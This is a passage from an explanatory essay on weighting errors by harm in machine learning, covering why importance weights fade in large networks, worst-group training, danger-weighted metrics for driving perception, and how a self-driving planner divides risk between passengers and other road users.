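More flexible models gained little from the weights. XGBoost, which combines hundreds of decision trees, already caught 99.8% of near misses in the main simulation without them. Weights matter when fitting some examples means getting others wrong, which seldom happens in a model that can fit nearly every example. In large neural networks, weights can lose their effect altogether for this reason.

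### Why weights can fade

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 photographs of each. They weighted one animal up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the networks strongly favoured the more heavily weighted animal. After 1,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, the share of test photographs that they labelled as dogs no longer depended clearly on the weights. The same happened with a language model used to judge whether two sentences had the same meaning.

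The reason is that a large network can separate its training data, meaning that it can put every training example on the correct side of its boundary. A small example shows why this matters. Put a pedestrian at +1 and a car at −1 on a line. The model can choose the position of the boundary, b, and the steepness, s, with which its score rises on moving away from the boundary. The pedestrian's margin, or how far its score is on the correct side, is s(1 − b), and the car's is s(1 + b). Once both examples are well inside the correct side, cross-entropy is close to e^(−margin). With a weight of w on the pedestrian, the total loss is then roughly

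w e^(−s(1 − b)) + e^(−s(1 + b))

and the best boundary is b = −ln(w) / (2s).

If w is 256 and s is 5, the boundary is at −0.55, and the model classifies everything from there upwards as a pedestrian. The model can always reduce the loss further by increasing s, because both examples are already on the correct side and nothing penalizes greater confidence. As s increases, the boundary moves towards the midpoint, where it would be without weights, so the heavier weight only delays that move. The boundary is at −0.055 when s is 50 and at −0.006 when s is 500.

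Stopping training early preserves the weight's effect by keeping s small. L2 regularisation, which penalises large internal numbers in the network, also preserves it by keeping s from growing without limit. But in both cases the effective weight depends on a setting that developers usually choose for other reasons. A pedestrian weight of 256 puts the boundary at −0.55 if the penalty holds s at 5, and at −0.055 if it holds s at 50. Byrd and Lipton ask how anyone could choose the penalty in a principled way. Dropout, another common form of regularisation, switches off random parts of the network during training. It doesn't limit s, and it didn't restore the weight's effect.

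Weights may also have little effect on real street scenes, even though these are messier than photographs of cats and dogs. When Byrd and Lipton gave 5% of the training photographs the wrong label, the networks could still fit all of them, and the weights still had little effect. The weights kept some effect in networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, but Byrd and Lipton couldn't establish why. According to *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026), the mathematical theory describes the final result exactly only in limited settings, so developers can't rely on it to predict what a particular detector will do.

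*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025) repeated the cat and dog experiments with ratios of up to 128 to 1. The networks' predictions converged after about 230 epochs, whatever the weights. L2 regularisation again restored some of the weights' effect when the training set had equal numbers of cats and dogs, but not when one animal was rarer. Vo suspects that differences in the amount of training data may explain this discrepancy. The failure on imbalanced data is discouraging for harm weighting, since pedestrians in danger are usually rare in the data.

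Many developers stop training long before the weights lose their effect. Byrd and Lipton note that people usually train the language model for three or four epochs on a new task, whereas the most extreme weights took over 100 epochs to stop mattering. Lyssenko and colleagues trained with their safety-adapted loss for only about four. A company that keeps training because average accuracy is still rising is at greater risk. It could announce a pedestrian weight of 10 and end up with a detector that behaves as if the weight were 1. Training a second copy without the weight and comparing the two would reveal this.

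### Ways to keep a weight working

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, trace the fading to the shape of the loss. Cross-entropy falls exponentially as the margin grows, so a small increase in margin can cancel out even a large weight. They replace its tail with one that falls more slowly, such as 1/margin. In the example of one pedestrian and one car, the loss becomes

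w / (s(1 − b)) + 1 / (s(1 + b))

Increasing s now shrinks both terms by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the best boundary. With a weight of 256 the boundary stays at −0.88, however long training goes on.

Wang and colleagues tested this on neural networks trained until they fitted every example. One task used ten cats for every dog, and the other was to recognise hair colour in celebrity photographs, where blond men were rare. With weights, the new loss beat cross-entropy by up to 9 percentage points on balanced test sets. A rival loss designed for uneven data did 2 points better on cats and dogs after more thorough tuning. Discarding surplus examples of the common classes was also competitive.

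The best weights were larger than the imbalance. In the setting that Wang and colleagues analysed mathematically, the weight should be roughly the cube of the imbalance, so a class that is ten times rarer would need a weight of about 1,000. The weight in the loss therefore no longer has a simple meaning as a measure of relative harm. In the pedestrian and car example, a weight of 100 gives the pedestrian ten times the car's margin, which isn't the same as treating her injury as 100 times as bad. A developer who uses this method should try several training weights and choose the one that gives the least total harm on new data, with each error there weighted by its harm.

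Another option is to retrain only the network's last layer, as in *Thumb on the Scale* (2025), which studies weighting when the part being trained is too small to fit every example. Some errors must then remain, and the error weights influence which ones. The drawback for pedestrian detection is that the earlier layers don't change, so retraining can't add a feature the network never learned.

### Training for the worst-served group

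A developer can adjust the weights during training according to each group's loss, rather than fixing them in advance. Worst-group training minimises the loss of the group with the highest loss, rather than the average loss. The best-known version is group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) developed for large networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*.

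Training starts with an equal weight for every group. At each step, the algorithm takes an example from one group and calculates the model's loss on it, L. It multiplies that group's weight by e^(ηL), where η sets how quickly the weights change, and rescales all the weights to add up to 1. Then it updates the model, with a step proportional to the group's new weight. Suppose there are two groups, with a loss of 0.1 for cars and 0.9 for pedestrians, and η is 0.5. After one example from each, the pedestrians' share of the weight rises from 50% to 60%, and after another pair, to 69%. It keeps rising until the pedestrians' loss is no longer higher than the cars'.

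Without extra regularisation, group DRO hardly helped a large network. On the celebrity photographs, both group DRO and training on average error reached almost perfect accuracy on the training data for every group, so group DRO had no high-error group to weight more heavily. On new photographs, both methods classified only 41.1% of the worst group, blond men, correctly. The networks had memorised the few blond men in the training set without learning to classify others.

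A strong L2 penalty or early stopping prevents this memorising. The model then has to make some errors during training, and group DRO influences which groups they affect. The table compares average training, fixed frequency weights and group DRO after Sagawa and colleagues tuned the regularisation for each. They applied the frequency weights by sampling every group equally often. The bird task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and its smallest group is 56 photographs of waterbirds on land. The sentence task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it.

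| Accuracy for the worst group (average accuracy in brackets) | Average training | Frequency weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 63.7% (97.0%) | 88.0% (95.1%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| Hair colour | 47.8% (94.9%) | 83.3% (92.9%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| Sentence pairs | 66.4% (82.8%) | 64.8% (81.2%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |

These gains for the worst group are far larger than those from the safety-adapted loss, but average accuracy falls by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Fixed frequency weights achieve most of the gain on the two image tasks. On sentence pairs they do worse than no weights, because training favors the rare group and accuracy on the others drops. Part of group DRO's success on images comes from an adjustment for group size, which adds C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples. The adjustment is used because accuracy on small groups tends to be lower on new data than in training. In one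 comparison, it raised worst-group accuracy on birds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

The tasks suit the method unusually well because each contains a misleading shortcut, such as the water behind most waterbirds, and a model can do better on the rare group by ignoring it. Distant pedestrians, by contrast, are hard to detect because the sensor returns so few points from them. Their loss stays high whatever the model does, so group DRO might keep increasing their weight and give nearer pedestrians less.

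More recent results are also mixed. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) tested models on Adult, a set of census records, after changing the mix of education levels. Worst-group accuracy was 8% with average training, 56% with group DRO and 61% with a new variant. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found steady, moderate gains from group DRO across datasets, but larger gains from two rival methods. In one artificial task, average training got nearly the whole minority group wrong. Group DRO got about half of it right, but accuracy for the majority groups fell.

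### Who belongs to which group?

Group DRO requires a group label for each training example, and these labels are hard to get for chatbot users in a crisis. Some newer methods infer groups from the model's behaviour, but they may still need labels at a later stage. *ProME* (2026), for example, trains without group labels but uses labelled validation data to choose the final model.

Group labels can also be too coarse. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the smallest bird group, and worst-group accuracy fell notably for most methods. Group DRO also did worse after the change once the labels were corrected. It had appeared to improve only because the original data labelled three species of landbird as waterbirds. A detector that does well on pedestrians as a group could fail in the same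 way near a hospital, where more of them use wheelchairs.

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, train models without group labels. Their method ignores every example whose loss is below a cutoff and, for the rest, squares the amount by which the loss exceeds the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.95, a loss of 0.5 counts as 0, a loss of 1.45 counts as 0.25 and a loss of 1.95 counts as 1. A badly served group will tend to have many examples above the cutoff, even if nobody knows who is in it. They prove that, with a suitable cutoff, their objective limits the loss of every group above a chosen minimum size.

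The method's weakness is that wrongly labelled examples also have high losses. If someone has labelled a lamp post as a pedestrian, the method will strongly push the detector towards classifying lamp posts as pedestrians. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge this problem and consider the method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans, because the groups it protects in practice may differ from those known to suffer discrimination.

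### When badly served people leave

Hashimoto and colleagues focused mainly on what happens when a company keeps retraining a model on its current users. People who get poor results tend to leave, so the next training set contains fewer people like them, and the next model serves that group worse. They model the number of users in a group after each round as the number who stayed plus the number who joined.

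Suppose two groups each gain 1,000 new users a round, and the share of users who leave equals the model's error rate. If the error rate is 20% for both groups, each settles at 5,000 users. If retraining then lowers the error rate to 10% for one group and raises it to 50% for the other, the first grows to 10,000 users and the second shrinks to 2,000. The overall error rate falls from 20% to 16.7%, and the company has 2,000 more users than before. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) points out that overall accuracy can improve because the badly served group is disappearing from the data.

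In a simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues, two groups started with the same size and similar accuracy. When the model was trained to minimize average error, small random differences between the groups grew, and in most runs one group's accuracy dropped sharply after about 300 rounds. With their method, accuracy for the worse-served group stayed at about 80%.

They also tested software that suggests the next word, using tweets in African-American English and in standard American English. They asked 1,000 online workers to type tweets with its help, then simulated how the user groups would change. For African-American English, their method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share of users who would continue from 70% to 85%, with only a slight decrease for standard English. The workers were copying assigned tweets, so they weren't necessarily speakers of the dialect,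 and the departures of users were only simulated.

The feedback loop is a more obvious risk for chatbots than for cars. A user who gets a harmful reply may stop using the chatbot, and a company that trains on users' preferences would then lose that person's later ratings. Pedestrians can't stop using the street in the same way, but a car company that collects data mainly where its service runs smoothly could create a similar gap in its data.

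### High loss does not mean severe harm

Group DRO compares groups by their loss, which depends on how often and how confidently the model is wrong. If the average loss is 0.9 for parked trailers and 0.5 for pedestrians, the algorithm shifts weight to the trailers. The loss does not account for the fact that a mistake about a pedestrian is far more likely to kill someone.

It can also trade misses against false alarms at an arbitrary rate. Sagawa and colleagues define groups by the correct answer and another attribute, so a pedestrian detector might have one group for night scenes with a pedestrian and another for empty night scenes. Suppose training brings the error rate in both groups to 5%. If there are 1,000 empty scenes for every scene with a pedestrian, the car brakes needlessly 1,000 times for each pedestrian it misses. That ratio depends on how rare pedestrians are at night, regardless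 of how much harm a miss or a needless stop does.

A developer could multiply each group's loss by a severity estimate before picking the worst group. With a severity of 10 for pedestrians and 1 for trailers, the weighted losses become 5 and 0.9, and the training weight shifts to pedestrians. But the developer then needs a harm weight, which worst-group training seemed to make unnecessary. Maximin also still counts only the worst-off group, so the trailers' loss could rise from 0.9 to 4.9 in exchange for a tiny improvement for pedestrians.

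Collecting more data from badly served groups avoids some of these problems. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) varies how much training data comes from each group to raise accuracy on a balanced test set, and finds that accuracy for the worst-performing group tends to rise too. A company building a pedestrian detector could collect new recordings of wheelchair users at night, for example, and could use severity estimates to decide which recordings to pay for first.

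## Measuring driving perception by the danger of what it misses

After training a pedestrian detector with harm weights, a company still has to check whether the detector misses fewer people in danger. Mean average precision, the standard score for detectors, can't be used to check this because it ignores how much danger each pedestrian is in. Since 2020, researchers have proposed several scores that give dangerous errors more weight. These scores reveal serious errors that the standard score doesn't, but none of their tests has gone beyond simulated collisions to measure injuries.

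### What mean average precision already weights

A detector assigns a confidence score to every object it reports. If developers lower the confidence threshold, recall rises and precision usually falls. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall for one class of object. A detector that finds 60% of pedestrians without a false alarm, and doesn't find the rest at any threshold, has an average precision of 0.6. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of these figures over all classes.

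Averaging over classes gives each object in a rare class extra weight. In the street scene with 950 cars and 50 pedestrians, finding one more car raises recall on cars by 1/950, and finding one more pedestrian raises recall on pedestrians by 1/50. The two classes count equally in the average, so each pedestrian counts 19 times as much as each car. This is the same multiplier as the frequency weight, and it has the same fault of reflecting rarity rather than harm. In the nuScenes driving data, for example, road barriers are one of ten classes, so they contribute as much to mAP as pedestrians do.

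Half of the nuScenes detection score (NDS) comes from mAP, and half from how accurately the detector measures the position, size, heading, speed and other attributes of the objects it finds. A missed pedestrian affects only the mAP half. *GraphBEV++* (2026), which presents a new detector, still reports mAP and NDS, along with a version of mAP that accounts for heading accuracy.

Within a class, these scores don't depend on where the car is going. In *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) point out that a false alarm directly in front of the car lowers a detector's mAP about as much as one 30 metres behind it.

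### Does the mistake change the car's path?

Philion and colleagues' alternative, PKL, measures how much a detector's errors affect the car's path planner. They train a planner on recorded human driving to predict where the car will be over the next four seconds, then run it once with the true objects and once with the detected ones and compare the predictions. Suppose the planner gives a 90% chance of stopping and a 10% chance of driving on when it has the true objects, but 20% and 80% when the detector has missed a pedestrian. The difference, measured by KL divergence, is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. Missing a pedestrian adds nothing if it doesn't change the planner's predictions.

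An online survey asked people which of two sets of errors was more dangerous. Across 730 responses, they agreed with PKL rather than NDS 79% of the time. The team chose scenes on which the two scores disagreed, and it acknowledges that some respondents may not have understood the task.

*The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (Guo, Caesar and colleagues, 2020) applied PKL to every entry in the nuScenes detection contest. PKL and mAP ranked the detectors similarly overall, with a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 would be perfect agreement). Among the stronger detectors the correlation was only 0.47, so the choice of score matters most when a company is choosing between good detectors.

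One detector's mAP fell from 0.53 over all scenes to 0.37 at night, but its PKL improved from 0.77 to 0.30 (lower is better). Guo and colleagues suggest that planning is easier at night because there are fewer objects, especially pedestrians. A detector can therefore have a good PKL at night and still pose a high risk to each pedestrian who is out.

How much an error changes the car's path is also an unreliable guide to harm. Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, compare a car that makes a long detour around a wrongly located traffic cone with a car that swerves slightly and hits one. The detour changes the path more, but the collision is worse. Their score, TIP, uses the planner's costs to measure how far an error shifts the comparison between the best action and the alternatives. Suppose the planner assigns a cost of 100 to hitting a pedestrian and 5 to braking hard.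 With a pedestrian ahead, braking is better by 95. If the detector misses her, driving on looks better by 5, a shift of 100. If the missed object is a cone with a collision cost of 10, the shift is only 10.

TIP therefore takes its harm weights from the planner. If the planner penalizes hitting a pedestrian no more than hitting a car, TIP will give no extra weight to missing the pedestrian. Ten human drivers judged 258 pairs of scenes on which the scores disagreed, and sided with TIP over NDS 82% of the time and over PKL 61% of the time.

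TIP also depends on how the car brakes. Li and Yang removed a stationary vehicle from the view of a car travelling at 14 metres per second, or about 50 km/h. For a car that brakes gently and needs about 30 metres to stop, the worst miss was at 30 metres, since the car would have hit anything closer even with perfect detection. This agrees with the earlier definition of an error's harm, which compares the system with the same system without the error. But braking too late to avoid a crash can still save a life. If the same car detected a pedestrian at 20 metres, it would hit her at about 32 km/h instead of 50, which in the Saadé model lowers an 80-year-old's risk of death from 29% to about 7%. TIP can reflect this only if the planner's cost function for a crash depends on impact speed.

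### Multiplying danger by injury

Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, a paper first published in 2020, build the likely injury into the score itself. They start from ordinary detection accuracy and multiply it by a factor for the worst collision that a missed object could lead to. The factor is 0.9 if the collision would have almost no effect, 0.75 if it might cause minor injuries, 0.5 if it might cause serious ones and 0 if it would probably kill someone. In their example, a detector finds five of nine road users and raises no false alarms, so its precision is 100% and its recall 56%. One of the people it misses is a cyclist on a collision course, and the score is 0. (The team had raised the speeds in the recording to create the possible collision.)

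A score of 0 draws attention to the cyclist but is a poor measure of progress, because a detector that found everyone except the cyclist would also score 0, as would one that found nobody.

The factor can change which detector ranks highest. Of three detectors tested on a simulated motorway, RRC found only 4% of the objects and had the lowest mAP, at 0.04, but the highest safety score, at 0.19. YOLOv3 found 23% of the objects and had a safety score of 0.14. Volk and colleagues conclude that RRC found the objects most relevant to a collision. They may be right, but they didn't test whether a car using RRC would crash less often.

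In December 2025, Gamerdinger and colleagues proposed EPSM, which gives each missed object a weight equal to its criticality times the severity of the possible collision. For vehicles, criticality is close to 1 when a collision is one second away and close to 0 when it is four seconds away. It is always 1 for a pedestrian within about 5 or 6 metres. Severity comes from injury models, including the Saadé formula. The worst miss then counts 16 times and the second worst 4 times:

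S = 1 − (16w₀ + 4w₁ + w₂ + …) / (16c₀ + 4c₁ + c₂ + …)

Here c is an object's criticality, and w is its weight if the detector missed it and 0 if not. Suppose three objects each have a criticality of 1, and the detector misses only one of them, a pedestrian with a severity of 0.8. The score is 1 − 12.8/21, or 0.39. Without the multipliers it would be 0.73. The designers chose the multipliers 16 and 4, and a company that preferred 8 and 2 would get different scores from the same errors.

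EPSM's severity scale gives pedestrians priority in a less visible way. It converts a 50% chance of serious injury into a severity of 0.4 for a pedestrian but 0.2 for someone in a vehicle, a priority weight of 2. At a 75% chance, the severities are 0.6 and 0.5, so the priority weight falls to 1.2. It is hard to think of a moral reason for pedestrians to lose priority as the crash gets worse. The scale also compresses differences in the risk of death. At 50 km/h, an 80-year-old pedestrian is ten times as likely to die as a 30-year-old, but their severities are 0.74 and 0.60.

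Gamerdinger and colleagues tested EPSM on 159 simulated crash scenarios, using a statistical model of a laser sensor instead of a real detector. In one scenario, the sensor misses a car approaching from the left and about to collide. Over 28 images, the F1 score stayed between 0.76 and 0.93, while EPSM's object score fell from 0.74 to 0.04. The drop confirms that the formula responds to an approaching crash, as its designers intended. But the object score doesn't count false alarms, so a detector could get a perfect score by reporting pedestrians everywhere.

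Verbal labels make these scores look more settled than they are. The 2020 paper calls a score between 0.4 and 0.6 "good" and EPSM calls it "bad", although both describe that range as a low probability of minor injuries.

### How hard would the car have to brake?

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, measure errors in physical units and keep misses separate from false alarms. For a miss, they calculate the hardest braking the car would need to avoid a collision. If the car is closing on an object at speed v, the object is R metres ahead and moving steadily, and the system takes t seconds to react, the required deceleration is

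a = v² / (2(R − vt))

A car travelling at 14 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, must brake at 3.8 m/s² to stop for a person standing 30 metres ahead and at 6.2 m/s² for one at 20 metres. Kaul and colleagues treat 4 m/s² as critical and anything above 6 as an emergency. For a false alarm, they multiply the average needless braking by how long the phantom object lasts. One phantom that lasted 19 seconds would have slowed the car by about 26 km/h. A third measure is the sideways acceleration needed to steer around the object.

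Between 65% and 93% of the errors were below the critical thresholds, so a plain count of errors exaggerates the danger. The separate totals also show a trade-off. The table compares two detection systems on cars in nuScenes.

| | AB3DMOT | BEVFusion |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 70% | 60% |
| Critical misses | 696 | 919 |
| Critical false alarms | 4,816 | 454 |

BEVFusion has 223 more critical misses but 4,362 fewer critical false alarms. It is therefore the better choice unless a critical miss is more than about 20 times as bad as a critical false alarm. A developer still has to decide how much worse a miss is.

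The totals are unreliable because they depend heavily on how the study decides whether a collision is possible. Kaul and colleagues consider a wide range of places each vehicle could reach and ignore lanes. This filter kept 98% of the missed objects, while a stricter one that follows a single predicted path kept 2%. About 90% of the critical missed cars were outside the car's path, typically more than 20 metres to one side. The study covered only cars and trucks, so it provides no evidence about pedestrians. Kaul and colleagues recommend their measures for finding errors that deserve a closer look, and advise against using them to certify a system as safe.

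These scores can't be used to detect dangerous misses while a car is driving either, because calculating them requires the true position and movement of every object, including those the car missed. This information comes from labels that people add to recordings afterwards.

### Which pedestrians are critical?

Weighting errors by criticality requires a test for which objects are critical, and most existing tests were designed for vehicles. In *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving*, Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues (2026) compared several of these tests on pedestrians in simulated traffic.

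| Test | Critical pedestrians it flags | Flagged pedestrians who are critical |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 3% | 99% |
| RSS safety distances | 28% | 61% |
| Time to accident | 97% | 9% |
| New pedestrian test | 45% | 96% |

Time to collision extrapolates each road user's current movement, so it misses someone who is standing at the kerb and about to step off. The new test flags a pedestrian if the car could reach any of the places she could get to at a fast walk. Its F1 score is 0.57, compared with 0.39 for the best older test. It still misses more than half of the critical pedestrians, so a detector could fail to detect many people in danger without losing any points.

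The percentages also depend on how the team decided which road users were really critical. The team derived some labels from older criticality tests and others from geometry, rather than observing danger directly. Under the geometric rule, a pedestrian is critical if the area she could walk to overlaps the car's path. The new test relies on much the same idea, which gives it an advantage. A machine-learning model trained on the labels reached an F1 score of 0.94 across all road users, but that score measures how well the model reproduces the labelling rule, not whether the rule identifies the people most likely to be hurt.

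### Choosing test images by risk

Developers can also apply the weighting when they choose test images. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, describes an audit that tests a small pedestrian detector on 200 images from a pool of 1,000. Each image gets points for conditions that make a missed pedestrian more likely or more dangerous, such as 0.23 for people close to vehicles, 0.19 for darkness and 0.15 for small or distant pedestrians. A language model suggested the conditions, and Hüger reviewed them and set the points by judgement. The detector missed a pedestrian in a risky condition in 98.5% of the 200 images with the most points, compared with 34.0% of the images in a random sample.

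Most of this increase follows from the definition. A missed pedestrian counts only if the image has at least one point, and 634 of the 1,000 images had none. A random sample could therefore score at most about 37%, while the chosen images, which all had points, could score up to 100%. The detector missed a smaller share of pedestrians in the chosen images (87.3%) than in the random ones (95.5%).

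The audit can also miss the images that matter most, because it relies on a detector's output to recognise small pedestrians, crowds and people near vehicles. If that detector finds nobody in an image, the image gets no points for any of these and will probably stay out of the audit, even if it shows someone in the road. Points for darkness and glare don't depend on the detector, but the pool contained only two dark images and three with glare. Hüger acknowledges both problems and recommends reporting which conditions an audit has barely covered. Choosing images by risk is still a sensible way to use limited inspection time if the audit also includes some random images as a check.

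### Do better scores mean fewer injuries?

In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) report the most direct test of detection scores. They put 16 detectors into the same simulated car, drove each along 36 city routes and counted collisions. Average precision correlated strongly with the number of collisions, at 0.903 (ignoring the sign), and NDS did about equally well, at 0.907. Two scores based on how far the planned path changed did worse, at 0.770 and 0.653. A version of mAP that gives nearby objects more weight did best, at 0.955.

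This result favors simple weighting by distance over planner-centric scores, but it rests on only 16 detectors. With so few, a measured correlation of 0.903 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.74 to 0.97, so the advantage of distance weighting may be chance. Eight of the detectors were half-trained versions of the other eight, and almost any score can separate a half-trained detector from a finished one. Schreier and colleagues didn't test PKL, TIP or the score by Volk and colleagues. They also counted every collision equally, whether the car scraped a van or ran over a pedestrian.

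Evidence for other safety scores is of the same kind. Liao and colleagues' score measures whether a detector's box covers the whole object as viewed from the car, and they compared it with collision rates in simulation. Kaul and colleagues report that better coverage goes with less danger of collision.

The link between safety scores and simulated driving is weaker for complete driving models. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models' results on recorded traffic with their results in a simulator where other road users react. The models' collision scores on the recordings had a correlation of only 0.45 with their overall driving scores in the simulator, compared with 0.83 for their scores for making progress. In *iPad* (2025), which compared versions of a single driving model, better collision scores on recordings went with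 worse driving in the simulator. One possible reason is that recorded traffic can't react to what the car does.

A perception score can correlate poorly with a driving score and still predict harm, because the driving score has its own weights. The simulator benchmark multiplies a model's score by 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and, under one version of its rules, 0.70 each time the model drives too slowly. Two spells of slow driving multiply the score by 0.49, which lowers it slightly more than hitting a pedestrian does. A researcher who chooses perception scores because they predict the driving score is accepting these weights.

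Serious collisions are also too rare for small tests to measure reliably. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) describes a method that needs no labels while the car is driving. It inserts hypothetical objects into the planner's input to find where a missed object would matter, then uses the results to decide where to run the detector. In simulation, 2 of 465 runs ended in a preventable collision, compared with 5 to 8 for the alternatives. A difference that small could easily be chance, and the paper presents the experiment as a test of braking behaviour rather than of driving safety.

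Researchers could use simulation to estimate injuries without waiting for real crashes. A simulator can record who was hit and how fast, and the injury curves used to estimate severity could convert each simulated collision into a probability of death or serious injury. Adding up these probabilities would give each detector's expected injuries, and researchers could then check whether a danger-weighted score predicts them better than plain mAP does. The comparison should use detectors with similar mAP, since a company would struggle to choose between those.

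## Dividing risk between passengers and others when a car plans its path

A car that detects everyone around it still has to decide how close to drive to each of them. If it has a lorry on its left and a cyclist on its right, moving 20 centimetres to the right makes its passengers slightly safer and the cyclist slightly less safe. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2019), in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, argue that routine choices such as lane position shift risk from one group to another, and that the shift shows up only in statistics. They compare this to the effect of bull bars, rigid metal frames on the front of a vehicle that protect it but make a collision worse for a pedestrian. That difference also shows up only in data from many crashes.

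Tiny increases in risk can add up to many deaths across a fleet. If the extra 20 centimetres raise a cyclist's risk of death by one in 100 million on each pass, and the fleet's cars pass cyclists two billion times a year, about 20 more cyclists will die each year. An investigator of any one of these deaths would probably blame something else. Total road deaths might be falling at the same time, because the cars protect their passengers so well.

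Telling the car to brake whenever in doubt doesn't settle how to divide risk between passengers and others. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* points out that cars distribute risk in regular traffic, where no crash is imminent. In a representative German survey, the manoeuvres people preferred differed significantly from those that merely avoid a collision.

### How the Munich planner chooses a path

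Geisslinger and colleagues designed their planner to divide these risks deliberately. It first generates many short candidate paths. A neural network predicts where the other road users will go, and how uncertain each prediction is, which gives the probability p of a collision at each moment. The planner multiplies p by the harm score H, the estimated probability that the collision would seriously injure the person. Each person's risk on a path is the highest value this product reaches:

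R = max (p × H)

The planner takes the highest value because it can't simply combine the risks of hitting the same person at successive moments, which are not independent. The drawback is that a long, close pass can score no worse than a brief one. If a cyclist's risk is 2 in 10,000 at each of three moments, R is 2 in 10,000, although the true risk could be as high as 6 in 10,000.

Next, the planner sets aside any path whose risk exceeds a maximum acceptable value, R_max. It scores each remaining path by adding up penalties for risk, discomfort and lost time. If every path exceeds R_max, the planner scores the set-aside paths by risk alone. The car starts along the path with the lowest score, and the planner repeats the process at the next time step.

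The risk cost is

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

where the w's are weights and the four terms, for n road users, are

J_B = (R₁ + … + Rₙ) / n

J_E = Σ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / number of pairs

J_M = (largest Hᵢ)^γ

J_R = Σ rᵢRᵢ

J_B is the average risk, which a utilitarian would minimise. J_E is the average gap between two people's risks. J_M is the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, and is meant to express the maximin principle. J_R gives less weight to people responsible for the danger, where each person's responsibility, r, ranges from 0 (not responsible) to just under 1.

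### A cyclist and an oncoming car

Suppose the car approaches a cyclist from behind on a two-lane road while another car is coming in the opposite lane. The probabilities and harm scores below are invented, and much higher than in ordinary traffic to keep the arithmetic simple. The table counts the people in each car as one road user and ignores any harm to the passengers from hitting the cyclist.

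| | Close pass | Wide pass | Staying behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist's collision probability × harm | 1% × 0.3 | 0.1% × 0.3 | 0.1% × 0.1 |
| Cyclist's risk, per 10,000 | 30 | 3 | 1 |
| Head-on collision probability × harm | 0 | 0.1% × 0.6 | 0 |
| Risk in each car, per 10,000 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Average risk, per 10,000 | 10 | 5 | 0.3 |
| Average gap, per 10,000 | 20 | 2 | 0.7 |
| Worst harm | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

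Staying behind is best on all three measures, so the car will overtake only if the lost time counts for more than the added risk. The weight a company gives to a few seconds of delay may therefore matter more to the cyclist than how it balances the ethical principles.

If R_max is 20 in 10,000, the planner rules out the close pass. If R_max is 40, the close pass remains available. The wide pass is better on the terms for average risk and average gap, but the close pass is better on the term for worst harm, because it avoids any chance of a head-on crash.

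Equal weights on these formulas don't give the principles equal influence. With γ = 1, the worst harm almost entirely determines the score. The close pass scores 0.001 + 0.002 + 0.3 = 0.303, and the wide pass scores 0.0005 + 0.0002 + 0.6 = 0.6007, so the planner would choose the close pass even though it makes the cyclist's risk ten times as high. Geisslinger and colleagues include the exponent γ to compensate for J_M ignoring probability, but here γ would have to be about 12 before the planner chose the wide pass. The imbalance would be greater in real traffic, where the risks would be much smaller but the harm scores would stay the same.

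A different problem with the equality term is that it can favor raising the safest person's risk even when this helps nobody. Suppose the cyclist's risk on the wide pass doubles from 3 to 6, with no benefit to anyone. The average risk rises from 5 to 6, but the average gap falls from 2 to 0. With equal weights, their sum falls from 7 to 6, which the planner treats as an improvement. This is the levelling-down objection in practice. It can arise whenever the equality term has more than half the weight of the average-risk term, so a developer could prevent it by keeping the equality term's weight at or below half.

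### Discounting people who cause the danger

Geisslinger and colleagues assign responsibility on three grounds. The first is breaking a traffic rule. The planner works out everywhere a person could legally be at each moment, and if a collision could happen only outside that area, the person is responsible for it. The second is driving a vehicle. Drivers always get a small responsibility because their vehicles' mass brings danger into traffic. The third is having had room to avoid the collision, as the rear driver does in a rear-end crash.

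The discount for drivers works like a priority weight for everyone else. If the oncoming driver has a responsibility of 0.2, 80% of the risk in that car should count in the average, so a risk to the cyclist counts 1.25 times as much as the same risk to someone in that car. The discount for rule-breaking can disadvantage pedestrians. It is partly meant to discourage them from relying on driverless cars to stop, but Geisslinger and colleagues concede, as Kauppinen does, that software can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one fleeing danger.

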